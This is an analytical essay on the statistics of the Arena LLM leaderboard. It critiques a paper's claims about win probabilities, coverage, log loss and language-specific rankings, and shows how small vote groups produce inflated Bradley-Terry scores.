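The site's scores have moved since May, but the gap between first and fiftieth place has stayed about the same. A third-party copy of the board from 7 May 2026 lists first place at 1,503 ± 6 and fiftieth at 1,444 ± 6. Arena's full table from around mid-November lists first place at 1,526 ± 10 and fiftieth at 1,471 ± 4. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, so anyone can check the scores for a particular date.

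| Comparison | Lead in points | Chance of winning, base 10 | Chance of winning, natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 4 May 2026, 1st against 50th | 50 | 57% | 53% |
| Arena, 7 May 2026, 1st against 50th | 59 | 58% | 54% |
| Arena, mid-November 2026, 1st against 50th | 55 | 58% | 53% |
| Arena, 22 November 2026, 1st against 15th | 34 | 55% | 52% |
| Moondra and colleagues' fit, 1st against 10th | 72 | 60% | 54% |
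| Moondra and colleagues' fit, 1st against 50th | 268 | 82% | 66% |

The last two rows come from Moondra and colleagues' own global ranking, which they fitted to the Arena 140k dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1,144 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1,072 and GPT-4o mini is fiftieth with 876. The 0.53 in the abstract describes the live site, which listed hundreds of models, but a reader would probably assume it describes this ranking because the preceding sentence is about the 52 models in the dataset. In this ranking, the first model should beat the fiftieth in 82% of votes, and even the mistaken formula would give 66%.

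The natural-log formula also conflicts with another of the paper's results. The highest and lowest scores are 277 points apart, so the formula would give no model more than a 67% chance of winning. But the paper reports that its global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in about a tenth of votes. That is possible in base 10, where a 147-point lead gives a 70% chance of winning. The error therefore seems to be confined to the conversion table and the claims based on it.

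"The top 50" is also a poor basis for comparing the two rankings, because fifty models are nearly all of the 52 in the dataset but only about 12% of the more than 420 on Arena's board in November. The top 12% of the dataset is six models, and they span 56 points, almost exactly as many as the top 50 on the live board. Adding models to a leaderboard brings their scores closer together, even if voters are no more divided than before.

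### A small lead can be certain

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the votes are too few to show which of two models is better. It doesn't mean that the difference is small. If two models meet in n votes, a 95% interval around the winner's share extends about 0.98/√n on either side. For that interval to exclude 50%, n must be at least

n = (0.98 / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the winner's observed share.

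| Winner's share | Lead in points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 |
| 53% | 21 | 1,070 |
| 55% | 35 | 380 |
| 58% | 56 | 150 |
| 60% | 70 | 96 |

So an ordinary amount of data would be enough to detect even a true 53% share of the votes. If the better model's true share is 53%, the minimum of 1,070 votes gives only about an even chance of a clear result, because the observed share may fall below 53%. About 2,200 votes would raise that chance to 80%.

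Few pairs meet that often. In the Arena 140k dataset, the average pair has about 67 decisive votes, enough to measure a model's share only to within 12 percentage points. Bradley-Terry scores are more precise because they combine each model's results against all its opponents. In November the leader had 4,273 votes and the fiftieth model had 64,196. If the errors in their scores are independent, the leader's 55-point lead is about ten times its standard error. The margin of error is then 11 points, which gives the leader a 56% to 59% chance of beating the fiftieth model.

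That calculation shows that the leader has the higher score overall. But the 58% for this pair is still a prediction from the Bradley-Terry formula, and a direct comparison could turn out differently, as it did for the two Llama 3 models that Bakshi and colleagues studied.

The top 50 models form 1,225 pairs, and in 685 of them (56%) the two models' published intervals don't overlap. If all 50 models were equally good, chance would separate fewer than about ten pairs. This count is rough but cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the scores clearly differ. The leader's interval is entirely above those of 47 of the other 49 models.

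Arena uses a stricter rule and treats two models as tied if their ranges of possible ranks overlap. Only 331 of the pairs (27%) are separate by that rule. It can tie models whose scores clearly differ. In the November table, the leader could rank anywhere from first to third and the fourth-placed model anywhere from third to tenth. Both ranges include third place, so the two models count as tied, even though the bottom of the leader's score interval is 3 points above the top of the other's.

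Under either rule, ranks in the lower half of the top 50 are very uncertain. The fiftieth model could rank anywhere from 29th to 61st, and the 29th model is only 10 points ahead of it, which implies winning 51% of votes. Models this close can fairly be called "indistinguishable". The same is true of the models from third to seventh place in Moondra and colleagues' own ranking, which are within 5 points of one another.

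A difference can also be certain but too small to matter. One Anthropic model on the November board has 153,897 votes and an interval of ±2 points. A lead of about 3 points would be enough to distinguish two models with that many votes, but the better one would win only 50.4% of the votes between them.

### What a 58% chance means for a user

Arena counts each tie as half a win, so a 58% chance means that fewer than 58 out of 100 voters would pick the leader. About 23% of the November votes involving the leader had no winner. If that rate holds against the fiftieth model, 100 votes would split into about 46 for the leader, 31 for the other model and 23 for neither. The leader would then take 60% of the decisive votes. In the version of the leaderboard that Arena publishes without ties, the first model leads the fiftieth by 71 points, which also corresponds to 60%.

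Someone who asks 20 questions a day would therefore prefer the leader's answer about nine times, prefer the other model's about six times and have no preference about five times. Whether that difference is worth paying for depends on the price and on how much a worse answer matters. On 22 November, Arena put the median cost of a task at $0.05 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and $0.01 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which was 46 points behind. The leader would win about 57% of votes between them. A user might reasonably choose the cheaper model for drafting routine emails but pay for the leader when a hard question needs the best available answer.

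Win rates alone aren't enough to choose between top models, because a vote for a slightly nicer phrase counts the same as a vote against a dangerous error. A 58% win rate could reflect many trivial improvements or a smaller number of important ones.

The scores also extend far below those of the top 50. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, scored 1,277 in the November table, and the leader should beat it in about 81% of votes. So the global ranking does separate strong models from weak ones, but it is much less useful for telling which of two current models from leading companies is better.

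### First place can depend on a few votes

The order at the top is much less secure than the gap between first and fiftieth. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed.

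Removing two votes from an Arena dataset of about 57,000, or about 0.003% of the data, swapped the top two models. Both were preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo, released a few months apart. They are still tied in Arena's November 2026 table, where each has 1,313 ± 4 points after more than 90,000 votes.

Rankings from MT-bench, a set of multi-turn test questions judged partly by experts, were much sturdier. Changing the leader required removing roughly 3% of the judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and carefully written questions explain the difference. They also found no consistent difference in fragility between rankings based on human votes and rankings based on AI judges.

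Huang and colleagues removed the votes whose loss would change the ranking most. Losing two votes at random would almost never have had the same effect, so the study is weak evidence for the claim Moondra and colleagues cite it for, that rankings are unreliable because of "variance" when votes drop out. The test is most informative about whether a few mistaken or dishonest votes could decide first place, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't measure.

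The percentage also makes the result sound more surprising than it is. Most votes on a leaderboard don't involve either of the top two models, so the votes that decide between them are a small share of the total. On the November 2026 board, the leader had 4,273 votes and was 4 points ahead of second place. Removing one of its wins against an equally strong opponent would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so removing about 50 such wins would erase its lead. Those 50 votes are about 1.2% of the leader's record but only 0.0005% of the 9.2 million votes that Arena reported on 18 November.

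Lowering the leader's score to the fiftieth model's would be much harder. By the same kind of calculation, it would require removing almost 700 wins, or about a sixth of all the leader's votes. A ranking can therefore be fragile at the top and still correctly place the leader above the fiftieth model.

Arena's intervals already show that first place is uncertain. The 4-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the top two models could each rank anywhere from first to third. With a 4-point lead, the first model would win 50.6% of votes against the second, so a vote between these two is close to a coin flip.

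### Why the contests are close

Moondra and colleagues attribute the small spread of scores to groups of voters with conflicting preferences. Pooling such groups does push win rates towards 50%, but so do several other things. Each of the following would produce the 58% that separates first place from fiftieth:

| Explanation | How it could produce 58% |
|---|---|
| Similar quality | Every voter has a 58% chance of preferring the leader on every prompt |
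| Easy prompts | The models are even on 80% of prompts, and the leader wins 90% of votes on the other 20% |
| Voter error | The leader's answer is always better, but voters notice 16% of the time and otherwise guess |
| Opposed groups | The leader wins 70% of votes from 70% of voters and 30% of votes from the rest |

Which model a person should use depends on which of these possibilities is true. If the models are similar, the choice hardly matters. If most prompts are easy, the leader is still worth using for the hard ones. If voters often miss errors, the leader is much better than its score indicates, and more careful judges would prefer it by a wider margin. If voters form two groups with opposite preferences, 30% of people would be better off with the other model. The leader is then 147 points ahead in one group and 147 points behind in the other, but its pooled lead is 56 points.

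Similar quality must explain part of the result, because the top 50 are the best of several hundred models, and 33 of the 50 in the November table come from just three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some entries are the same model running with different settings. On 22 November, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points with high reasoning effort and 1,496 without that setting, a small gap that can be explained without conflicting groups of voters.

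There is less support for the idea that easy prompts hide large differences among the best models. If they did, the gaps should widen on difficult prompts. On Arena's board for hard English prompts, first place scores 1,544 ± 19 and tenth scores 1,520 ± 6. That 24-point gap is slightly smaller than the 29-point gap on the main board, but its margin of error is about 20 points, so the true gap could be much wider. Easy prompts may also matter more when comparing models that are further apart, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in LMSYS's topic-by-topic test.

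Votes without a winner can help a little to separate these explanations, since people who can't tell two answers apart should often call a tie. Comparing Arena's leaderboards with and without ties suggests that about 34% of Llama 3 70B's votes had no winner, compared with 23% for the current leader. This is only weak evidence that voters don't find the newest models harder to tell apart, because the two models faced different opponents, prompts and voters, Arena changed its site in between, and a voter who picks a winner may be guessing.

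Opposed groups of voters could still exist alongside all the other causes, and the mix of causes could differ from one pair of models to the next.

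## Why does the global ranking predict so few votes with confidence?

Moondra and colleagues report that their global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of votes. The spread of the scores is enough to account for a figure of about 10%, since a ranking of closely matched models predicts similarly middling probabilities even when all voters are alike. Moondra and colleagues instead attribute the figure to hedging, where a pooled model predicts middling probabilities because it must fit groups that vote in opposite ways. Hedging can happen, and it can conceal strong preferences, but it isn't needed to explain a figure this low.

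### The cost of not knowing the group

Log loss scores a prediction once the result is known, and equals −ln p if the prediction gave the actual winner a probability p. It is 0.105 when the winner was given 90%, 0.693 at 50%, and 2.303 at 10%, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Bradley-Terry fit already minimises total log loss on the votes, because this is the same as maximising their log-likelihood.

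Suppose two equally large groups vote between models a and b, and voters pick a 90% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second. Someone who doesn't know a voter's group has to make the same prediction for everybody. The best such prediction is 50%, which gives a log loss of 0.693 nats on every vote. Predicting 90% for a would give an average loss of 0.325 in the first group but 2.083 in the second, or 1.204 overall. Someone who knows the group can predict 90% or 10% accordingly, with an average loss of only 0.325. The difference between 0.693 and 0.325, which is 0.368 nats, is the amount of information group membership provides about the vote.

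In general, let

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the lowest average loss anyone can achieve on votes that a wins with probability p. If group g casts a share π(g) of the votes and picks a with probability p(g), the best pooled prediction is p̄ = Σ π(g) p(g), and

value of knowing the group = H(p̄) − Σ π(g) H(p(g))

This is the mutual information between the group and the vote. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every group picks *a* equally often.

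| Groups' chances of picking a | Group sizes | Pooled prediction | Loss, group unknown | Loss, group known | Value of knowing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50–50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 90% and 10% | 70–30 | 66% | 0.641 | 0.325 | 0.316 |
| 70% and 30% | 50–50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 90% and 60% | 50–50 | 75% | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| 50% and 50% | 50–50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

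With a 70–30 split, the larger group raises the prediction to 66%. The average log loss per vote is then 0.482 in the larger group and 1.012 in the smaller one. Predicting 50% for every vote would give a loss of 0.693, which is better for the smaller group but worse on average over all voters.

Three rows of the table have the same pooled prediction of 50%, but the value of knowing the group ranges from 0 to 0.368. A pooled prediction near 50% therefore can't show whether voters fall into groups with different preferences. A positive value also doesn't prove that the groups prefer different models. In the row with 90% and 60%, both groups prefer a and differ only in how strongly.

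### What the 10.3% figure counts

Coverage is the share of votes for which a ranking gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability. Moondra and colleagues express this threshold as a margin λ, the largest probability the ranking may give the loser, so a 70% threshold means λ = 0.3. At this margin, they report the global ranking's coverage as 10.3% in their introduction and about 11% in their results section.

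It would be easy to read this as meaning that the ranking fails on nine votes out of ten. If the higher-scoring model wins about 63% of decisive votes, as the scores imply, 100 votes divide roughly as follows:

- In 10, the favourite won and the ranking had given it at least 70%.
- In 53, the favourite won and the ranking had given it between 50% and 70%.
- In 37, the other model won.

A model needs a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 Elo points, to have a 70% chance of winning. Few pairs of models in the Arena 140k dataset are that far apart. The average gap is about 80 points and the largest is 277. If the gaps follow a bell curve with that average, about 14% of pairs have a lead of 147 points or more. Leads in those pairs average about 190 points, so the favourites should win about 75% of votes, counting each tie as half a win. If ties are as common in those pairs as in the whole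 dataset, the favourites should win about 80% of decisive votes. Only the votes they win count towards coverage, so expected coverage is about 11%, even if all voters share the same scores and differ only by chance.

The same estimate also matches the reported coverage at a lower threshold. A 65% chance requires a lead of about 108 points, which gives an expected coverage of about 21%, the same figure that Moondra and colleagues report for the global ranking. The estimate depends on how the scores are spaced, and spreading them more evenly between the known values raises expected coverage at the 70% threshold to about 15%. Still, the reported figure is close to what one would expect from the scores alone. As with cancelled votes, this doesn't prove that voters agree.

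Coverage is also a flawed measure of quality because it rewards exaggerated confidence. Suppose a beats b in 64% of votes. Predicting 64% covers none of those votes at the 70% threshold and gives an average log loss of 0.653. Predicting 95% covers 64% of the votes, but its log loss is 1.111, much worse than predicting 50%. Multiplying every score in a ranking by ten would greatly increase coverage without changing the order or adding any information about the models.

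### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration and sharpness help explain why low coverage is ambiguous. A forecast is calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It is sharp if its probabilities are far from 50%. Someone who gave the left-hand model a 50% chance in every ordinary battle would be close to calibrated, because neither side has much of an advantage, but the forecast would be useless for predicting which model wins a given battle.

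More confident predictions are better only if they stay calibrated. If every voter prefers a to b 55% of the time, the right prediction is 55%. If every pair in a ranking were like this, the ranking would predict no votes with at least 70% confidence, and knowing which group a voter belongs to wouldn't help. Moondra and colleagues call global rankings "uninformative at the level of individual votes" and attribute this to strong differences between subpopulations, but close contests between similar models would make individual votes just as hard to predict.

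Calibration over all votes doesn't rule out hedging either. In the example with two equal groups, the pooled prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated overall because model a wins half the votes, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points within each group. An analyst has to check calibration separately for each group to find such errors.

On Arena, the pooled fit is fairly well calibrated. Bakshi and colleagues tested its predictions on held-out votes and found that the predicted odds between related models, such as two versions of the same model, were about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. A predicted 60% should have been about 61%. This error is small, and only about 11% of the votes were between related models. It also needn't come from disagreement among voters, since near-copies may be easier to tell apart.

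### Close matches are not hedging

Moondra and colleagues call some of the hedging "by design" because Arena tends to match similar models. It would be clearer not to call this hedging, because matching close models changes which predictions the ranking has to make, but not how accurate they are. Suppose 14% of pairs have a lead of at least 147 points, and Arena shows those pairs half as often as the others. They then account for 7.5% of votes, and coverage falls from about 11% to 6% without any change in voters' preferences.

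Arena's 2025 votes show no clear sign of strong matchmaking of this kind. Coverage is about what it would be if every pair were equally likely to be matched, but the estimate is too rough to rule out such matchmaking. As with cancellation, giving every pair equal weight would remove the effect.

### Testing for hedging on new votes

Low coverage is evidence of hedging only if knowing a voter's group improves predictions. The test has to use votes left out of the fitting, because a separate ranking for each group always fits that group's votes at least as well as the global ranking does. The extra scores can fit both real preferences and chance results.

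A standard approximation shows how much this matters. Fitting k free parameters to n votes makes the average log loss on those votes lower than the loss on new votes by about k/n. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free score differences:

| Votes used for the fit | Approximate flattery per vote |
|---|---|
| 89,193 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 |

For comparison, the global scores imply an average loss of roughly 0.64 on decisive votes, about 0.05 better than a coin flip. Moondra and colleagues note that the 10.3% figure comes from the same votes they used to fit the ranking. This hardly matters for the global ranking, which would probably do almost as well on new votes. But in a group with 2,000 votes, testing on the same votes overstates performance by about half the ranking's advantage over a coin flip. A group with 50 votes has fewer votes than free score differences, so the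 approximation no longer holds.

A fair test of whether group rankings predict votes better than the global ranking would set aside, say, a fifth of the votes in each group. An analyst would fit both kinds of ranking to the remaining votes, pulling models' scores in small groups towards their global scores to limit overfitting, and compare log loss on the votes set aside. Any reduction in log loss from using the group rankings would estimate how much the group reveals about a vote. The analyst would then have to check whether the reduction came from preference reversals or from groups that favour the same models with different strength. The section "Do votes within one language or task agree more?" examines how well group rankings fit their own votes.

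### Prompts add more information than pairs do

Knowing which two models are competing helps only a little in predicting a single vote. Bakshi and colleagues measured log loss with ties as a third outcome. Assigning each outcome equal probability gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.099 per vote. Bradley-Terry scores reduced this to about 1.050 on held-out votes, an improvement of less than 5%.

More complicated models of the same votes barely helped, improving log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote. Some had several extra parameters for each language model and could represent patterns that a single score can't, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If votes are much more predictable than the global ranking suggests, the missing information must come mainly from the prompt, the answers or the voter rather than the record of wins and losses.

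Knowing the prompt helps predict votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry score for each competitor on that prompt. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested it on 41,507 others. The global ranking predicted the test votes better than a constant guess, and the best prompt-based model's improvement over the global ranking was several times as large.

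This is good evidence that the global ranking averages over predictable differences between prompts. For example, the prompt-based model predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. A single score for each model averages over the two tasks, which makes the ranking's predictions less confident. But this could happen even if every voter agreed about which answer to each prompt was better.

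Predictions can also improve without the favourite changing from prompt to prompt. Frick and colleagues built routers that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. On Arena, the best one scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the best single model available to it. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. This modest gain suggests that, among the strongest models, knowing the prompt more often changes the estimated size of the favourite's advantage than the choice of favourite.

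### What a reader of the answers can predict

A predictor that reads both answers has a further advantage, because it can notice that a usually reliable model has made a mistake. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on decisive arena votes:

| Type of prompt | Votes | Proprietary model picked the winner | Public model picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| Generic | 376 | 74% | 60% |
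| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 72% | 66% |

The proprietary model predicted about 75% of the 891 votes correctly, and the public model about 62%. The samples are small, with a margin of error of about 4 points for generic prompts and 6 for maths, but the proprietary model clearly beats the roughly 63% accuracy expected from always picking the higher-scoring competitor in the Arena 140k dataset. If the proprietary model's confidence were calibrated, 75% accuracy would mean an average log loss of at most 0.562, compared with roughly 0.64 for the global ranking. The comparison is only a guide because the votes come from different datasets.

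Other results fall in a similar range. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of paired answers from 17 datasets, some labelled by people and others by AI systems or test criteria. The judges agreed with the labels 66% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 72% when each judge rated the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and the researchers used each dataset to learn how much weight to give each quality. The best fine-tuned judge reached 76%.

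However, accuracy figures should be compared with a baseline such as always picking the stronger model. In an early LMSYS test, GPT-4's judgments matched visitors' votes 75.6% of the time, both when GPT-4 Turbo faced Llama 2 13B and when it faced GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo's win rates among visitors were 81% and 76% in those matchups, so always picking it would have done about as well without reading the answers. Reading the answers is most useful when the models are closely matched and their scores give little guidance.

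So a good part of the global ranking's uncertainty can be reduced, but much of the reduction comes from seeing how well each model answered on that occasion, which has nothing to do with opposed groups of voters. The 75% figure is also not a ceiling, because these predictors have no information about the voter. If two people would choose different answers to the same prompt, even a perfect assessment of both answers can't determine which one a particular person will choose.

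## Do votes within one language or task agree more?

Voters in different languages may well prefer different models, but the most dramatic evidence comes from groups too small to rank 52 models. Moondra and colleagues report that votes agree far more within one language than across the whole dataset, though most of that apparent agreement would appear even if all voters were alike. Studies of larger groups find some signs of a difference between English and other languages, but don't establish its size or cause.

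### The 389 rankings

Moondra and colleagues grouped the votes by language, by language family, by task, by family and task together, and by language and task together. They used ten task labels, such as maths, code and creative writing, and sorted the 116 languages into about two dozen families. A vote can belong to several groups, so one on a Portuguese maths problem counts towards Portuguese, Romance, maths, Romance maths and Portuguese maths. They dropped groups with fewer than 50 votes and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each of the rest, which gave 388 subpopulation rankings in addition to the global one. They then measured how well each ranking predicted the votes in its own group.

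They report four main results:

- Grouping by language or family makes the gap between the highest and lowest scores "two orders of magnitude" wider, which they interpret as very consistent preferences.
- Language and family rankings give the actual winners higher probabilities than the global ranking does, and have lower log loss.
- Rankings for a task alone do little better than the global ranking.
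- The top five models in the global ranking move by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok 4, third overall, comes last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

Most of the groups behind these results are small. English accounts for slightly more than half of the votes. Judging by the counts that Khalaf and colleagues give for 23 of the models, Polish, Russian and Chinese together account for about another fifth. That leaves an average of roughly 250 votes for each of the other 112 languages, and dividing those votes by task makes the groups even smaller. Some prompts also seem to have the wrong language label, since the list includes Klingon and Volapük, and Latin had enough votes for its own ranking.

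The votes in a small group may also come from very few people. The longest session in LMArena's data has 118 votes, more than twice the minimum group size, so one visitor could cast many of the votes behind the model ranking for a language.

### Why small groups produce enormous scores

Suppose player A beats player B five times in a row. If p is A's chance of winning each game, the likelihood of this record is p⁵, which is highest at p = 1. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's chance of winning is 1 only if A's rating lead is infinite. Glickman (2026) uses this example in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* to show that a mathematically correct fit can still forecast poorly, since five games are not enough to establish that B will never win.

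Scores can also be infinite when there are many competitors. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, start from a condition that Lester Ford Jr. published in 1957. The scores are all finite unless the competitors can be split into two sets so that one set won every game between them. A single unbeaten model violates the condition, because it can form the winning set alone. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the models through comparisons isn't enough to keep the scores finite. There must also be a chain of wins from every model to every other.

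Without ties, 52 models need at least 52 votes to meet this condition, so a group with 50 votes can't meet it. Even 52 votes are enough only if the results form a single circle in which each model beats the next and the last beats the first. If the models are all equally good and 50 votes fall on random pairs, then on average about 7 models won't appear at all, 12 will have won every vote they took part in, and another 12 will have lost every one. It takes about 270 votes, on average, before every model has both won and lost at least once, and more if some models are much stronger than others.

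The enormous spreads most likely come from too few votes rather than strong agreement. In the global ranking, 277 points separate the first and last models. A spread 100 times as wide would be 27,700 points, or odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 on Arena's scale. Even the mistaken natural-log formula in the paper's appendix would give odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. A few hundred votes are not enough to support either figure.

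When a score has no limit, the reported number depends on when the fitting program stops. If one model has won every vote against another, each extra 400 points of lead makes the slope of the log-likelihood about ten times smaller. A program that stops when the slope falls below a millionth would stop at a lead of about 2,400 points. Leads add up along a chain of models, so twelve such leads would give a spread of almost 29,000 points. Butler and Whelan note that when a fitting program reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some of the scores don't exist.

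Statisticians can prevent this with regularisation, which pulls scores together when there is little data. One method that Glickman describes adds a small number of imaginary wins, δ, to each side of every pair. After five straight wins, the odds for the winner become (5 + δ) to δ:

| Imaginary wins for each side | Odds after a 5–0 record | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 417 |
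| 0.1 | 51 to 1 | 683 |
| 0.01 | 501 to 1 | 1,080 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

The same five votes can give a lead of 311 points or 1,080, depending on the analyst's choice of δ. Glickman suggests choosing the δ that best predicts votes left out of the fit. Arena includes a regularisation term in an extended version of its model, partly because a fit to a small sample may not have a unique solution. Moondra and colleagues say they fitted a "standard BT model" to each group but don't mention regularisation.

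### Four models and two separate contests

Too few votes can leave even the order of the models undecided. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from Italian creative writing. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental version of Amazon's Nova. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with a model from the second. The fitted ranking still put all four in order: Llama, o3, Nova, GPT-4.1 mini.

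Suppose there were only two votes, one on each pair. The likelihood would be

P(Llama beats GPT-4.1 mini) × P(o3 beats Nova)

If each winner leads by 400 points, this is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. If each leads by 800 points, it is 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the leads grow, which they can do without limit.

The votes also contain no information about how the two pairs compare. Adding 1,000 points to both o3 and Nova would leave the likelihood unchanged. All six orders that put Llama above GPT-4.1 mini and o3 above Nova can fit the votes equally well. Butler and Whelan call a predicted probability "arbitrary" when no chain of results connects two competitors in either direction.

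Regularisation would produce a single order, but not necessarily a meaningful one. Suppose Llama won three votes against GPT-4.1 mini, while o3 won one against Nova. Glickman's second method gives every model some imaginary results against a "phantom player" of fixed strength. With half a win and half a loss each, and the phantom player at 1,000 points, the scores are:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
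| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1,203 |
| o3 | 1,131 |
| Nova (experimental) | 869 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 797 |

This is the order in the Italian example. But if Llama had won one vote and o3 three, o3 would rank first and Nova last. The order depends entirely on which pair received more votes. In the real Italian data, results against other models may connect the two pairs, but a small group has few such connections.

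### Predicting votes already used in the fit

The lower log loss of the language rankings has a similar explanation. If coin flips decided 50 votes on random pairs of models, there would be nothing to predict. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would, on average, give the winner a 100% chance in at least 45 of them. The exceptions would be votes in a loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and 50 votes contain few loops. On new votes, the ranking would often give the loser a 100% chance.

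Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so small groups can be expected to show high confidence and low log loss whether or not their voters agree.

Comparing the language groups with random groups could correct for this, but only if the random groups were as small. In the paper, language groups had much wider spreads than random groups, and more predicted probabilities near 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give the size of the random groups or link to its code. But 50 votes drawn at random from the whole dataset would leave about as many unbeaten models as 50 votes in Hungarian. Random groups that small would have had enormous spreads too. The paper's random groups didn't, so they were probably much larger than many of the language groups.

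The differences between the other groupings fit this explanation. The ten task labels split more than 100,000 votes into large groups, and the task rankings had much narrower spreads than the language rankings. Grouping votes by both language and task produces some of the smallest groups, and the predictions for those groups were often close to 0 or 1.

The small gain from task labels is more trustworthy than the large gain from language, because overfitting has little effect in groups with thousands of votes. If voters disagreed strongly between tasks, the task rankings should have fitted clearly better than the global one. The prompt still matters, since Frick and colleagues found that a model given the prompt predicts votes considerably better than the global ranking does. Task labels are much cruder than the prompt itself. Some of them, such as "complexity" and "specificity", describe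 how demanding a prompt is, not what kind of answer the voter wants.

LMArena's published ranking software can fit this dataset in a few lines of code, so anyone could repeat the comparison using random groups of the same sizes as the language groups.

### How far chance can move a model

Ranks are also unstable when a group casts few votes. Suppose the voters in one language family have the same preferences as everyone else and cast 1,000 votes, spread evenly over the 52 models. By a rough calculation, chance alone would move the top five models by about 4 to 6 places on average, or about 8 to 10 places with 300 votes. The reported shifts of 5 to 14 places are therefore not much larger than chance could produce in families with a few hundred votes.

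Chance especially affects Grok 4's score because the model had few votes. It came out on 9 July 2025, and the dataset ends on 25 July. Its confidence interval in LMArena's sample output suggests that it took part in about 2,000 votes, roughly a fifth as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Afro-Asiatic languages supplied 1% of all votes, Grok 4 would have appeared in only about 20 votes in those languages, and its score there would have a margin of error of about 140 points.

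Grok 4's last place in Arabic is poor evidence that it was weak in Arabic, though it may have been. It is 226 points above last place in the global ranking, so bad luck would rarely put it last in any particular family. But five top models and about two dozen families give roughly 100 opportunities for an extreme result, and the paper highlights this one.

### The global ranking in smaller languages

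Another result in the same paper suggests that preferences are fairly similar across languages. Moondra and colleagues measured the global ranking's coverage separately for each language with at least 100 votes, using a 55% threshold. Coverage hardly changed with a language's number of votes (the fitted line had a slope of −0.003 on a logarithmic scale of votes), and they conclude that the number of votes doesn't explain why coverage varies between languages.

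This finding is also evidence about whether languages have conflicting preferences. English supplies more than half of the votes, and a language with a few hundred votes has almost no influence on the global ranking, so checking the ranking against a small language's votes is close to testing it on new data. If those voters' preferences were unrelated to the global order, coverage in their languages should fall from about 49% to 36%, judging by the spacing of the global scores. But the slope implies that coverage differs by at most two percentage points between a language with 100 votes and one with 50,000, and that it is slightly higher in the language with fewer votes.

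So on average, the global order works about as well for small languages as for large ones. Particular languages could still be exceptions, but some scatter is inevitable because chance can easily move the coverage of a language with only 100 votes by up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

### English, Polish, Russian and Chinese

Khalaf and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by using only four languages and 23 models. Their data include 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. They also compare each pair of models directly, so they don't need to fit a full set of scores to each language. For every pair, they add one to each model's win count, which moves lopsided records towards 50% without changing which model leads.

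The table shows the five pairs with the highest rates of preference reversal between languages. Each cell gives the number of votes and the model that led in that language:

| Pair | English | Polish | Russian | Chinese | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | 54, Claude | 17, Gemini | 10, Gemini | 5, Gemini | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 64, Gemma | 13, Llama | 13, Llama | 8, Llama | 45.3% |
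| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 127, Mistral | 30, Llama | 14, Llama | 19, Llama | 44.3% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 115, o4-mini | 28, Gemini | 11, Gemini | 10, Gemini | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64, Claude | 20, Qwen | 8, Claude | 10, Qwen | 41.5% |

The Claude model in the first pair is Opus 4 Thinking in the paper's main text and Opus 4 without thinking in the appendix. Either way, it is the stronger model overall, but Khalaf and colleagues say that non-English voters clearly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash.

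A reversal rate of 47% doesn't mean that 47% of voters disagree with the rest. It is the chance that two languages, drawn at random in proportion to their votes on the pair, favour different models. If a share s of the votes comes from languages that favour the first model, the rate is

2 × s × (1 − s)

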